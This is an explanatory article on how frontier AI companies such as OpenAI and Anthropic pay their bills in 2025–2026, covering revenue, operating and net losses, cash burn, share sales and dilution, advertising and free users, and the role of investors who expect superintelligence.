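# Where AI companies get their money, and the role of investors who expect superintelligence

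## How frontier AI companies pay their bills

Frontier AI developers train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. They sell access to these models to chatbot subscribers and to businesses that use them in their own software and work. Several spend far more than they earn from these sales. Investors, suppliers, lenders and, for some developers, a richer parent company make up the difference.

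OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, expects to use up about $45 billion more cash in 2026 than its business brings in, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its revenue for the year should be about $35 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Customers would therefore cover less than half of roughly $80 billion in spending. Others may be willing to supply the rest partly because some investors expect AI to become far more capable and profitable than it is today. The gap also affects how much a chatbot user, whether paying or not, adds to what the company can spend.

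### The developers and who stands behind them

Frontier AI companies get money from four sources. Customers pay for the product. Investors buy shares, which give them a part of the company's eventual value but no promise of repayment. Suppliers and lenders provide chips, cloud services or cash upfront, usually in return for a promise of later payment. If a developer belongs to a larger group, profits from the group's other businesses can also pay for its models. These sources overlap. For example, a chip maker may buy shares in a developer that then buys its chips.

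OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have no parent company to pay their bills. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, called it the first "pure-play" maker of frontier models to go public, meaning that it does not also run a rocket, search or social network business.

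Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of Alphabet, which had revenue of $127.6 billion and operating income of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Half of that revenue came from search and related products. In the same quarter, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital goods such as data centres and equipment, about a fifth more than the cash its operations produced, and raised money from investors by selling $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Much of that equipment serves Google's own products and its cloud customers, so the $51.4 billion does not measure DeepMind's costs.

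Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is in a similar position on a smaller scale. Its AI unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, released its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta had third-quarter operating income of $13 billion, after a $10 billion legal settlement, and capital spending of $34.9 billion. Its free cash flow for the quarter, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, was negative $2.1 billion.

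xAI, Elon Musk's developer of the Grok models, is part of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, which reports its AI business under the name "Super Intelligence". That business had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, but the figure includes rent from Anthropic and Google for computing capacity. Some of what looks like customers' money at xAI is therefore a cost at its competitors. The same business spent $16.4 billion on capital goods, more than twice its revenue, as EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) records.

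Finally, some laboratories have little or nothing to sell. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, planning to release no product until it had built safe superintelligence. Such a laboratory has no customers, so it covers nearly all its costs by selling shares.

### What the money buys

Frontier AI companies spend most of their money, directly or indirectly, on compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers using an enormous amount of data. A developer pays for the final training run and for the many experiments before it, most of which never reach a customer. Training costs depend mainly on the developer's ambitions. Once the model is finished, every question a user asks takes up chip time, so running costs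 rise with use, including use by people who pay nothing.

The third large cost is staff. Anthropic had only 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, but developers compete hard for researchers and pay many of them partly in shares.

Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the Financial Times verified. Of the $34 billion in costs, research and development took $19.2 billion, or 56%. Delivering the product to customers cost $7.5 billion, sales and marketing $5.7 billion, and administration $1.6 billion. All four categories include salaries. Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud supplier at the time, accounted for $17.2 billion of the total, about half, including $10.6 billion counted as research and development. Zitron thinks this $10.6 billion is most likely the cost of training, which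 would make training OpenAI's largest single expense, well ahead of the $6 billion that Microsoft charged for delivering the product.

### Revenue, losses and cash

News reports often give several different figures for what an AI company "lost" in the same year, and all of them can be correct. An invented company, Northlight, shows how. Northlight sells a chatbot, and its year looks like this:

| Northlight's year | $ billion |
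|---|---|
| Revenue: what customers pay | 10 |
| Cost of revenue: delivering what they bought, chiefly running models | −4 |
| Training and experiments | −8 |
| Staff and everything else | −4 |
| **Operating loss** | **−6** |
| Rise in the value of its convertible notes | −9 |
| **Net loss** | **−15** |

Northlight's revenue exceeds its cost of revenue by $6 billion, so it makes money on its customers overall. It has a $6 billion operating loss because it spends $12 billion on the next model and on running the company.

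The net loss also includes financing items, such as changes in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares later. When Northlight's shares become more valuable, so do the notes. Accountants record the increase as a loss because the company owes its noteholders something worth more than before, even though no cash has left the company. A company can therefore report a huge net loss because investors value it more highly.

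Cash burn is the cash that Northlight uses beyond what its business brings in. Its operating loss is $6 billion, but if $2 billion of its staff costs consisted of new shares, which use no cash, that leaves $4 billion. If Northlight also bought $3 billion of its own chips at the end of the year, its cash burn is $7 billion. The chip purchase isn't in the table yet because accountants spread it over the years in which the chips are in use. Northlight must take the $7 billion from its savings or raise it from somebody other than its customers, so cash burn is usually the most useful of the three figures for understanding who pays the bills.

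A company's operating loss, net loss and cash flow can differ widely. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, and a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). A revaluation of convertible notes made up $72.4 billion of the net loss. Over the same six months, the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, before capital spending. Customers covered nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs, although the net loss alone would suggest that the company was in serious trouble.

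OpenAI's 2025 accounts show the same pattern on a much larger scale. Its operating loss was $20.9 billion. Its net loss was $38.5 billion, after a revaluation charge of $41.6 billion and after OpenAI had assigned about $22 billion of losses to minority holders. Its cash burn was only about $8 billion, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Pay in shares probably explains part of the gap between the operating loss and the cash burn. *OpenAI's First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, 2025) lists stock payments to employees among the company's largest expenses in the first half of 2025.

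### Selling shares

Northlight decides to raise slightly more than its cash burn by selling shares. It has 900 million shares and sells investors 100 million new ones at $100 each, raising $10 billion. This is a primary sale, meaning that the shares are new and the company gets the money.

There are now a billion shares at $100 each, so the deal puts a value of $100 billion on the whole company. That figure includes the new money and goes by the name of post-money valuation. The new investors own a tenth of Northlight, and everyone who held shares before owns a smaller part of it; a founder who had 20% now has 18%. The dilution, meaning the share of the company that goes to the new investors, equals the money raised divided by the post-money valuation:

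$10 billion ÷ $100 billion = 10%

If investors had valued Northlight at $200 billion, its existing owners would have given up only 5% of the company for the same $10 billion. A high valuation therefore lets a company raise money by selling a smaller share of itself, and this is the main way investors' hopes for the distant future can help it buy chips today.

A month later, an early employee sells $50 million of existing shares to a pension fund. This is a secondary sale. The employee gets the money, Northlight gets nothing, and only the seller's stake shrinks. The distinction can be easy to miss in headlines about large share sales and in ordinary stock market trading, which is almost all secondary.

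Both Anthropic and existing shareholders sold shares in the company's initial public offering, or IPO. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before it lists, stated that the company would receive nothing from shares that existing holders sold. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic at first planned to sell 801.4 million shares and its seven co-founders 23.6 million. The offering later grew to 980 million shares at $83, worth $81.3 billion. Without the founders' 23.6 million shares, the total is $79.4 billion, which matches Oreskovic's figure for what Anthropic would raise.

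Anthropic's operations already bring in cash, but the company had $131 billion on hand before its share offering and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus (Mowshowitz, 2026). On those figures, the new shares will pay mostly for expansion, since revenue from existing customers nearly covers the current business.

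### AGI, superintelligence and patience

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. There is no generally accepted test for it, and companies that have used the term in contracts have defined it in their own ways. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

An investor who expects AI to do most intellectual work, or to become superintelligent, has a reason to accept losses that would alarm others. The market for chatbots and coding tools is large, but the world spends far more on wages for intellectual work, and a company that could supply that work might collect a good part of that money. Superintelligence might also produce inventions that nobody sells today. Such an investor sees the training on which Northlight spends $8 billion as the company's main purpose, and the chatbot as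 a way to help pay for it. The investor doesn't need to be confident of success. A 5% chance that a $100 billion company will be worth $4 trillion has an expected value of $200 billion, before adjusting for risk and the years of waiting, though the company will most likely never be worth $4 trillion.

The developers encourage this way of thinking to different degrees. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. If that claim is right, a developer that cuts research to become profitable sooner may end up with nothing to sell, which gives its investors another reason to be patient.

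Losses alone are poor evidence that investors expect superintelligence. Many companies have lost money for years while they grew, and their investors expected only that they would become large businesses. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times what it had been a year earlier, and growth like that would attract investors in any industry. Names are poor evidence too. SpaceX's "Super Intelligence" business, for example, earns rent from leasing out computers. Contracts, prices and what investors do with their own money are better evidence.

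### Two questions about consumers

"Do consumers fund AI companies?" can mean two things. The first is what share of a company's bills all its customers together cover, which can be calculated from its accounts, where these exist. Northlight pays out $17 billion in cash over the year and takes in $10 billion from customers, so they cover about 59%.

It can also mean asking what changes if one customer stops paying. That change is a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a subscriber pays Northlight $20 a month, or $240 a year, and running the model for this person costs $100 a year. If the subscriber leaves, Northlight loses $240 and saves $100, so it is $140 worse off. Whether it then spends $140 less on training depends on its access to funding. If investors will readily provide another $140 on the same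 terms, the training plan stays the same and the owners bear the loss through slight extra dilution. If Northlight is funding-constrained, meaning that it would spend more on its plans if it could raise more money on acceptable terms, the lost $140 may well come out of the training plan.

Customers could cover most of a company's bills even if losing any one of them would barely change what it builds. Losing one could also matter more, even if customers cover little of the bills, if investors watch subscriber numbers closely and value each subscriber highly. Free chatbot users complicate this further, because they pay nothing and use chip time but may see advertisements, may subscribe later, and add to the user count that the company shows its investors.

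## What customers pay and which costs it covers

OpenAI's revenue covered 38% of its operating costs in 2025 and about 43% in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue covered about 97% of its costs in that quarter. Consumers seem to pay for roughly a fifth of the costs at each company, so nearly all of the difference between the two companies comes from business customers.

### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

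Zitron published the main lines of OpenAI's audited income statement for two years:

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| Administration | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| **Operating loss** | **8.78** | **20.92** |
| Revenue as a share of all costs | 30% | 38% |

In 2025, OpenAI had $5.57 billion of revenue left after paying to deliver its products. That was about 43 cents of each dollar from customers, up from 28 cents in 2024. Sales and marketing cost slightly more than the $5.57 billion. Delivery, sales and marketing, and administration together cost $14.8 billion, which was $1.7 billion more than revenue, so OpenAI would have made an operating loss even if its research had cost nothing.

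OpenAI lost money even apart from research, mainly because of marketing. It spent about five times as much on sales and marketing as in 2024, while its revenue grew about three and a half times. If marketing had only kept pace with revenue, the business apart from research would have roughly broken even. Weak sales weren't the problem, since revenue beat the company's own target of $10 billion, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

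### Which costs did customers pay for?

A company puts the money from customers, investors and lenders into one pool and pays its bills from that pool. Any claim that customers paid for a particular cost therefore depends partly on which bills one counts first. For OpenAI's research in 2025, the same accounts allow very different answers:

| If customers' money goes first to | Customers paid for |
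|---|---|
| Delivery, marketing and administration | none of the research |
| All costs in equal proportion | $7.4 billion of research (38%) |
| Research | $13.1 billion of research (68%) |

The most natural choice is probably to apply revenue to the cost of delivering answers first, because subscribers pay for those answers and OpenAI would not have to produce them if it had no users. On this view, customers paid for the chatbot, while the research was done with investors' money.

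However, this year's research is also a cost of having customers next year, because many would probably move to a competitor with better models if OpenAI stopped training new ones. In the same sense, a car maker's customers pay for the design of new cars as well as for steel and labour, and few people would say that its shareholders pay for all the design work.

The cost categories also involve some judgement. The same chips can answer users' questions during the day and run experiments at night, and the company has to decide how to divide the bill. The 38% figure avoids these problems because it compares all revenue with all costs.

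### Anthropic's income and cash

Anthropic was recently in much the same position as OpenAI. In the first half of 2025 it had revenue of $1.2 billion and an operating loss of $2.1 billion, according to Nolan, so its customers covered a little over a third of its costs. In the first half of 2026 they covered 96%.

The half-year total combines two very different quarters. The table uses figures from Anthropic's amended prospectus, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and compute figures from Sacra, a research firm. The first-quarter column is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

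| Anthropic in 2026, $ billion | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| All operating costs | 6.4 | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| of which compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| **Operating profit or loss** | **−1.7** | **+1.0** | **−0.6** |
| Revenue as a share of all costs | 74% | 109% | 97% |

Anthropic's revenue from customers covered all its costs in the second quarter, with nearly $1 billion left over. In the third quarter, revenue rose by another $5.4 billion and compute costs rose by about $4.3 billion, but the company returned to a loss.

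Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to two expenses. It used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Anthropic would have made a profit without the donation charges, and would have broken even if the short-term compute had been about 11% cheaper.

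Anthropic's compute line isn't comparable with OpenAI's cost of revenue because, as Sacra points out, it includes spending beyond serving customers' requests. Readers can use it to see Anthropic's total compute spending, but not to work out what the company earns on each request, as they roughly can for OpenAI.

Anthropic's operations generated cash in the third quarter of 2026 even though it reported an operating loss. Sacra puts its cash from operations, before capital spending, at $6.6 billion for the first nine months of the year. Subtracting the $3.9 billion from the first half leaves about $2.7 billion for the third quarter. Stock-based pay and the donation charges explain most of the gap between that figure and the operating loss. Without them, Anthropic had an operating profit of $2.46 billion, according to 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the amended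 prospectus.

### Why the $80.7 billion loss was not money spent

Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 is far more than the company could have spent. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand in October.

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion through a convertible note, and the shares promised to the investor rise in value to $4 billion. The company records a $3 billion loss, but the whole debt disappears from its books when the note converts into shares. The existing shareholders bear the cost, because they own less of the company than they would if the investor had paid the current price.

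At Anthropic, such revaluations made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion, and Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted. In the third quarter, changes in the value of the notes and similar instruments made up $21.9 billion of a $23.3 billion net loss. Neither figure is much help in judging whether customers cover the company's costs.

### The third quarter of 2026

| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
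|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| Operating costs | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| **Operating loss** | **13.5** | **0.6** |
| Revenue as a share of costs | 43% | 97% |

News reports put OpenAI's loss for a single quarter at either $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion. The lower figure excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report on the Wall Street Journal's coverage. The higher figure, from the Financial Times, includes it. Dina notes that the quarter's loss is larger than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding.

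OpenAI's customers are covering a growing share of its costs. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reported that, excluding pay in shares, the company lost $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. Its total loss still grew, because costs rose by about $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. A company can improve its margin this way for some time and still need more outside money every quarter.

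The evidence for Anthropic's figures is stronger than the evidence for OpenAI's. Anthropic's third-quarter figures are unaudited, but they come from a prospectus, and US law makes a company liable for false statements in one. OpenAI's 2025 accounts are audited, but they were leaked. Its third-quarter figures come from a call with investors on 10 November, and journalists learned of them from documents and unnamed people. OpenAI declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

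Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic includes the full price of sales through cloud partners and records the partners' share as a marketing cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This difference makes Anthropic's revenue lead look larger than it is, but doesn't affect either company's loss.

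### OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI expects its revenue to triple in 2027 and its cash burn to fall slightly, according to Dina. The last row of this table is approximate because revenue differs slightly from cash received from customers.

| OpenAI, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13 | 35 | 105 |
| Cash burn | about 8 | 45 | 40 |
| Revenue as a share of cash spending | 62% | 44% | 72% |

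The share for 2025 is much higher than the 38% in the accounts because OpenAI didn't pay all of that year's costs in cash. For example, it paid staff partly in shares, and at the end of the year it still owed Microsoft $3.6 billion. In 2026 its cash spending nearly quadrupled while its revenue grew less than threefold, so it became more dependent on outside money.

OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2026 looks easy to reach. Its revenue for the first three quarters comes to about $22.4 billion, which leaves $12.6 billion for the fourth. At the end of September, the company's run rate was about $50 billion. A run rate is revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a full year. Three months at September's pace would bring in $12.5 billion, so OpenAI hardly needs to grow to meet the forecast.

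The forecast for 2027 is much more demanding, because it requires OpenAI's revenue to average more than twice September's pace over the whole year. Cash spending would rise from about $80 billion to $145 billion, and revenue from customers would have to grow by $5 billion more than spending. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and OpenAI still spent as planned, its cash burn would be $75 billion instead of the forecast $40 billion.

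Recent growth gives some reason to think OpenAI could do it. Its third-quarter revenue was at least two and a half times that of a year earlier, and Anthropic has grown much faster. But OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026 is about 80% higher than it had forecast. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) also reported that the company's $50 billion run rate was $20 billion below what it had told investors a month before.

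Even OpenAI expects to need outside funding for many more years. According to Dina, a company presentation from July projected negative free cash flow totaling $278 billion from 2026 to 2030.

### Consumers and businesses

OpenAI lists four sources of revenue in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Consumers buy monthly subscriptions. Businesses buy ChatGPT for their employees, often at a price per person, or "seat". Developers pay according to how much they use the application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model. Advertisers pay to appear in ChatGPT.

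Businesses and consumers each contributed about half of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, and the company had more than 100 million paying users, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that businesses now account for more than half. Reports on the quarter don't give dollar amounts for each source of revenue. The available figures come from the company and press reports, and no filing or audited account confirms them.

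On those figures, consumers and businesses each paid OpenAI about $5 billion in the quarter. If all 100 million paying users were consumers, they would have paid an average of around $17 a month each. Business revenue roughly doubled from the second quarter, an increase of about $2.5 billion, while consumer revenue grew by less than $1 billion. Businesses therefore supplied about three-quarters of OpenAI's revenue growth over that period.

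A small part of OpenAI's revenue comes from companies that partly own it. In 2025, SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million and Microsoft paid $303 million, according to Zitron. Together, these payments would be about 9% of OpenAI's revenue that year, if it counted them all as revenue.

Anthropic depends far more on businesses, which accounted for roughly 80% of its revenue, according to an interview in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that predates the public prospectus. In the twelve months through September, more than 1,900 customers each brought in over $1 million, and about 250 of them brought in over $10 million, according to the prospectus.

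Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion. If the 80% estimate is still right, they paid more than all of its consumers together, who paid about $6.6 billion.

Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means roughly that customers from a year ago now spend nine times as much. But an interviewee in Morningstar described the revenue as repeatable but not necessarily contractual, so customers who pay by use can cut back quickly.

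Competition also limits what the companies can charge. OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively this year. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter.

The revenue splits make it possible to estimate who covered each company's operating costs in the third quarter. This table counts advertising with consumers and treats everything outside Anthropic's 80% as consumer revenue:

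| Share of operating costs, third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | about 21% | about 19% |
| Businesses and developers | about 21% | about 77% |
| Not covered by revenue | about 57% | about 3% |

These estimates could easily be off by several percentage points, because the Anthropic split predates the quarter and the groups overlap. A programmer, for example, may pay for a personal subscription and use it at work. But errors of that size would not explain the difference between the companies. Consumers cover a similar share of costs at both, and Anthropic comes close to breaking even because it sells much more to businesses.

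### What free users cost

ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI, and a little over 100 million people pay for it, so about nine in ten users pay nothing.

OpenAI's leaked accounts have no separate line for the cost of serving free users. A company can record this cost as part of the cost of revenue, along with the cost of serving paying customers, or as sales and marketing, on the grounds that the free version attracts people who may pay later.

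Counting the cost of serving free users as marketing instead of cost of revenue can make a company's margin look much higher. Suppose that $3 billion of OpenAI's $7.5 billion cost of revenue in 2025 went on free users. If OpenAI moved that amount to marketing, it would appear to keep 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after delivery costs instead of 43, but its operating loss would be the same.

OpenAI probably includes much of the cost of free use in its cost of revenue. In 2025, Microsoft's charges accounted for $6.0 billion of OpenAI's cost of revenue and $0.5 billion of its sales and marketing expense. If OpenAI recorded free use as marketing, free use of Microsoft's computers cost at most $0.5 billion, which seems low for a product with so many users. The evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI also used other suppliers, whose charges could be in the marketing line.

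### How far advertising pays for them

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort", as Landymore recalls. By the end of August, the advertising business had tens of thousands of advertisers and was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in early December that annualized revenue from ChatGPT ads was $2 billion before the holiday season and reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a major online shopping day. The higher figure may reflect a seasonal peak (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026), so the $2 billion figure is probably a better guide to the normal pace.

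Actual advertising revenue for 2026 will be much lower than either figure, because the business started from nothing in February. If it grew fairly steadily between the reported dates, it will bring in somewhat less than $1 billion over the year, or under 3% of OpenAI's expected revenue.

Spread over about 900 million free users, $2 billion a year in advertising revenue comes to about $2.20 per person, or 19 cents a month. If running ChatGPT for the average free user costs less than $2.20 a year, advertising covers the cost of running the free version. If it costs $5 a year, the total is $4.5 billion and advertising covers less than half. Selling and displaying advertisements also costs money, so the break-even point is somewhat lower than $2.20.

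The 2025 accounts allow a rough estimate. If a third of that year's cost of revenue went to serving free users, that was $2.5 billion, and advertising at the pre-holiday pace would cover 80% of it. If two-thirds did, advertising would cover 40%. The cost in 2026 may well be higher because OpenAI's total costs have grown so much, although a given model tends to get cheaper to run.

Advertising therefore seems to pay for a substantial part of the free version, and it could soon pay for all of it if it keeps growing at this rate. But $2 billion of advertising revenue would cover only about 2% of OpenAI's operating costs, which come to about $94 billion a year at the third-quarter pace.

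## Money from owners: share buyers and parent companies

OpenAI's customers covered less than half of its costs in the third quarter of 2026, and share buyers have supplied much of the rest. They committed $122 billion in a round that ended in March, and by early December they had paid about $11 billion into another round. Anthropic raised about $117 billion when it listed in November, although it still had nearly all the money from its earlier rounds. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs sell no shares of their own. Their parent companies fund them from advertising and other profits that would otherwise belong to the parents' shareholders.

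### Who buys the shares

Venture capital funds are usually the first outside investors. They raise money from pension funds, universities and rich families, buy stakes in young companies, and aim to sell them within about ten years. Most of those companies disappoint, so a fund needs one or two to grow enormously. Anthropic is one that did. Fortune (2026) lists Spark Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, General Catalyst and Sequoia among its venture backers. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026, nearly 16 times as much. Anyone who bought at the lower valuation made somewhat less than 16 times their money, because part of the increase was cash from later investors.

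Growth funds and hedge funds tend to invest once a company has large sales. They pay far more per share than earlier investors but run less risk of losing everything, and they can often expect a stock market listing within a few years. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led Anthropic's May round. The November listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, including about $118 billion of new money. Excluding that money, the valuation was 43% higher than in May, so the May investors had gained roughly that much on paper in six months.

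Large asset managers look for similar gains with other people's savings. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* names Fidelity, T. Rowe Price, Baillie Gifford and Blackstone among the significant investors in the May round. Some of these firms run retirement funds, so people with pensions may own a small part of Anthropic through them.

Sovereign wealth funds invest a country's savings. Anthropic has money from funds in Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi. MGX, which Abu Dhabi set up in 2024 to invest in AI, has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Such funds can wait decades for a return, and the Gulf states want an income that will outlast their oil. Some also hope to attract data centres and AI businesses. Buying shares in several competing developers suits them because they don't have to guess which one will win.

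SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, is harder to classify. It has shareholders of its own, borrows heavily, and puts very large sums into a few companies that its founder, Masayoshi Son, believes in. In February 2026 it committed $30 billion to OpenAI, on top of its earlier investments. It may sell sooner than its enthusiasm suggests, because an investor with large debts can be forced to sell when prices fall.

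Technology companies want more than a return on their shares. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sell chips or cloud services to the developers they invest in, so part of their investment may come back as sales. Amazon and Google also resell Anthropic's models while offering competing models of their own. Their shares in Anthropic partly protect them, because they will gain from its success even if customers prefer Claude.

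Amazon and Google own about 28% of Anthropic, and their stakes were worth over $300 billion at the listing price, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. That is about $260 billion more than the two companies paid. Anthropic can't spend this paper gain, because it received only what Amazon and Google paid for the shares.

The public can buy shares once a company lists. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). That would be at most 196 million of the original 980 million shares, worth $16.3 billion. The shares closed at $88.91 on the second day of trading, 7% above the offer price, but Anthropic received none of the difference.

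Most of these owners have little control over how Anthropic spends their money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. Technology groups mostly hold "Class N" shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but normally carry no vote, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Shareholders who would prefer less research and earlier profits can sell their shares, but they can't easily make the company change its plans.

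### OpenAI's 2026 rounds

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment on 27 February. Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money and $840 billion after it, so the new investors would own about 13% of the company.

More investors joined over the following month and brought the total to $122 billion. About two dozen investors besides Nvidia and Amazon took part, including Microsoft, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Adding $122 billion to $730 billion gives $852 billion, the valuation that news reports used for the next several months.

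The round had many investors, but Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank provided 90% of the money. Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell OpenAI computing power, provided about two-thirds of the total. No more than $42 billion came from investors without such a business interest, and most of that was SoftBank's. The size of the round is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how much ordinary financial investors were willing to risk on OpenAI.

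OpenAI also couldn't spend the whole announced total straight away. Amazon, for example, agreed to pay $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion only if certain conditions were met. A conditional commitment like this still helps a company plan.

By September, OpenAI was in early talks to raise more money in a private round at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, and Altman had said that the company wouldn't list in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round*. OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but found too little demand and lowered its target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to a Financial Times report of 1 December summarised in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

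Investors wired $11 billion to OpenAI on 6 November. Six days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) repeated a higher figure from the broadcaster CNBC, which may include promises that investors had not yet signed or paid. The Financial Times report in December is probably more reliable. It again put the amount secured at about $11 billion and said that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. In early December, the company had a little over half of its reduced target and was still looking for up to $9 billion.

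At the rate OpenAI expects to burn cash in 2026, $11 billion would last about three months and $20 billion a little over five. The $122 billion March round matters much more to its survival. If all of it arrives, it would last about two years and eight months at the same rate, so a slow autumn round does not mean that OpenAI is about to run out of money.

OpenAI projects negative free cash flow totaling $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. If OpenAI raises the full $20 billion now, that and the March round would supply $142 billion, about half. Most of the rest would have to come from new investors, lenders or cash it held before 2026. OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to Faisal's summary.

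Despite the trouble with the round, OpenAI might have been able to raise $30 billion at a lower valuation. Selling $30 billion of shares at the $1.4 trillion it first wanted would have given new investors about 2.1% of the company. At the March valuation of $852 billion, the same money would have bought 3.5%. Existing owners could bear that difference, but many employees hold shares, and a fall in the shares' value could make them more likely to leave. It might also worry the suppliers and lenders who expect OpenAI to keep raising money.

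### Anthropic's last private round

In May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, which gave the new investors 6.7% of the company. Fourteen months earlier, investors had valued all of Anthropic at $61.5 billion, less than the new investors put in.

In March, OpenAI's existing owners gave up about 1.2% of their company for each $10 billion raised. Anthropic's owners gave up slightly less, about 1.0%, because their company's valuation was higher. OpenAI raised nearly twice as much as Anthropic but gave up 14% of the company, slightly more than twice the percentage Anthropic gave up.

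Buyers were also competing for Anthropic shares held by employees and early investors, while OpenAI's were reportedly less in demand, according to another Fortune article (June 2026). Such secondary trades help a company estimate what investors would pay for new shares, and Anthropic soon had a great many of those to sell.

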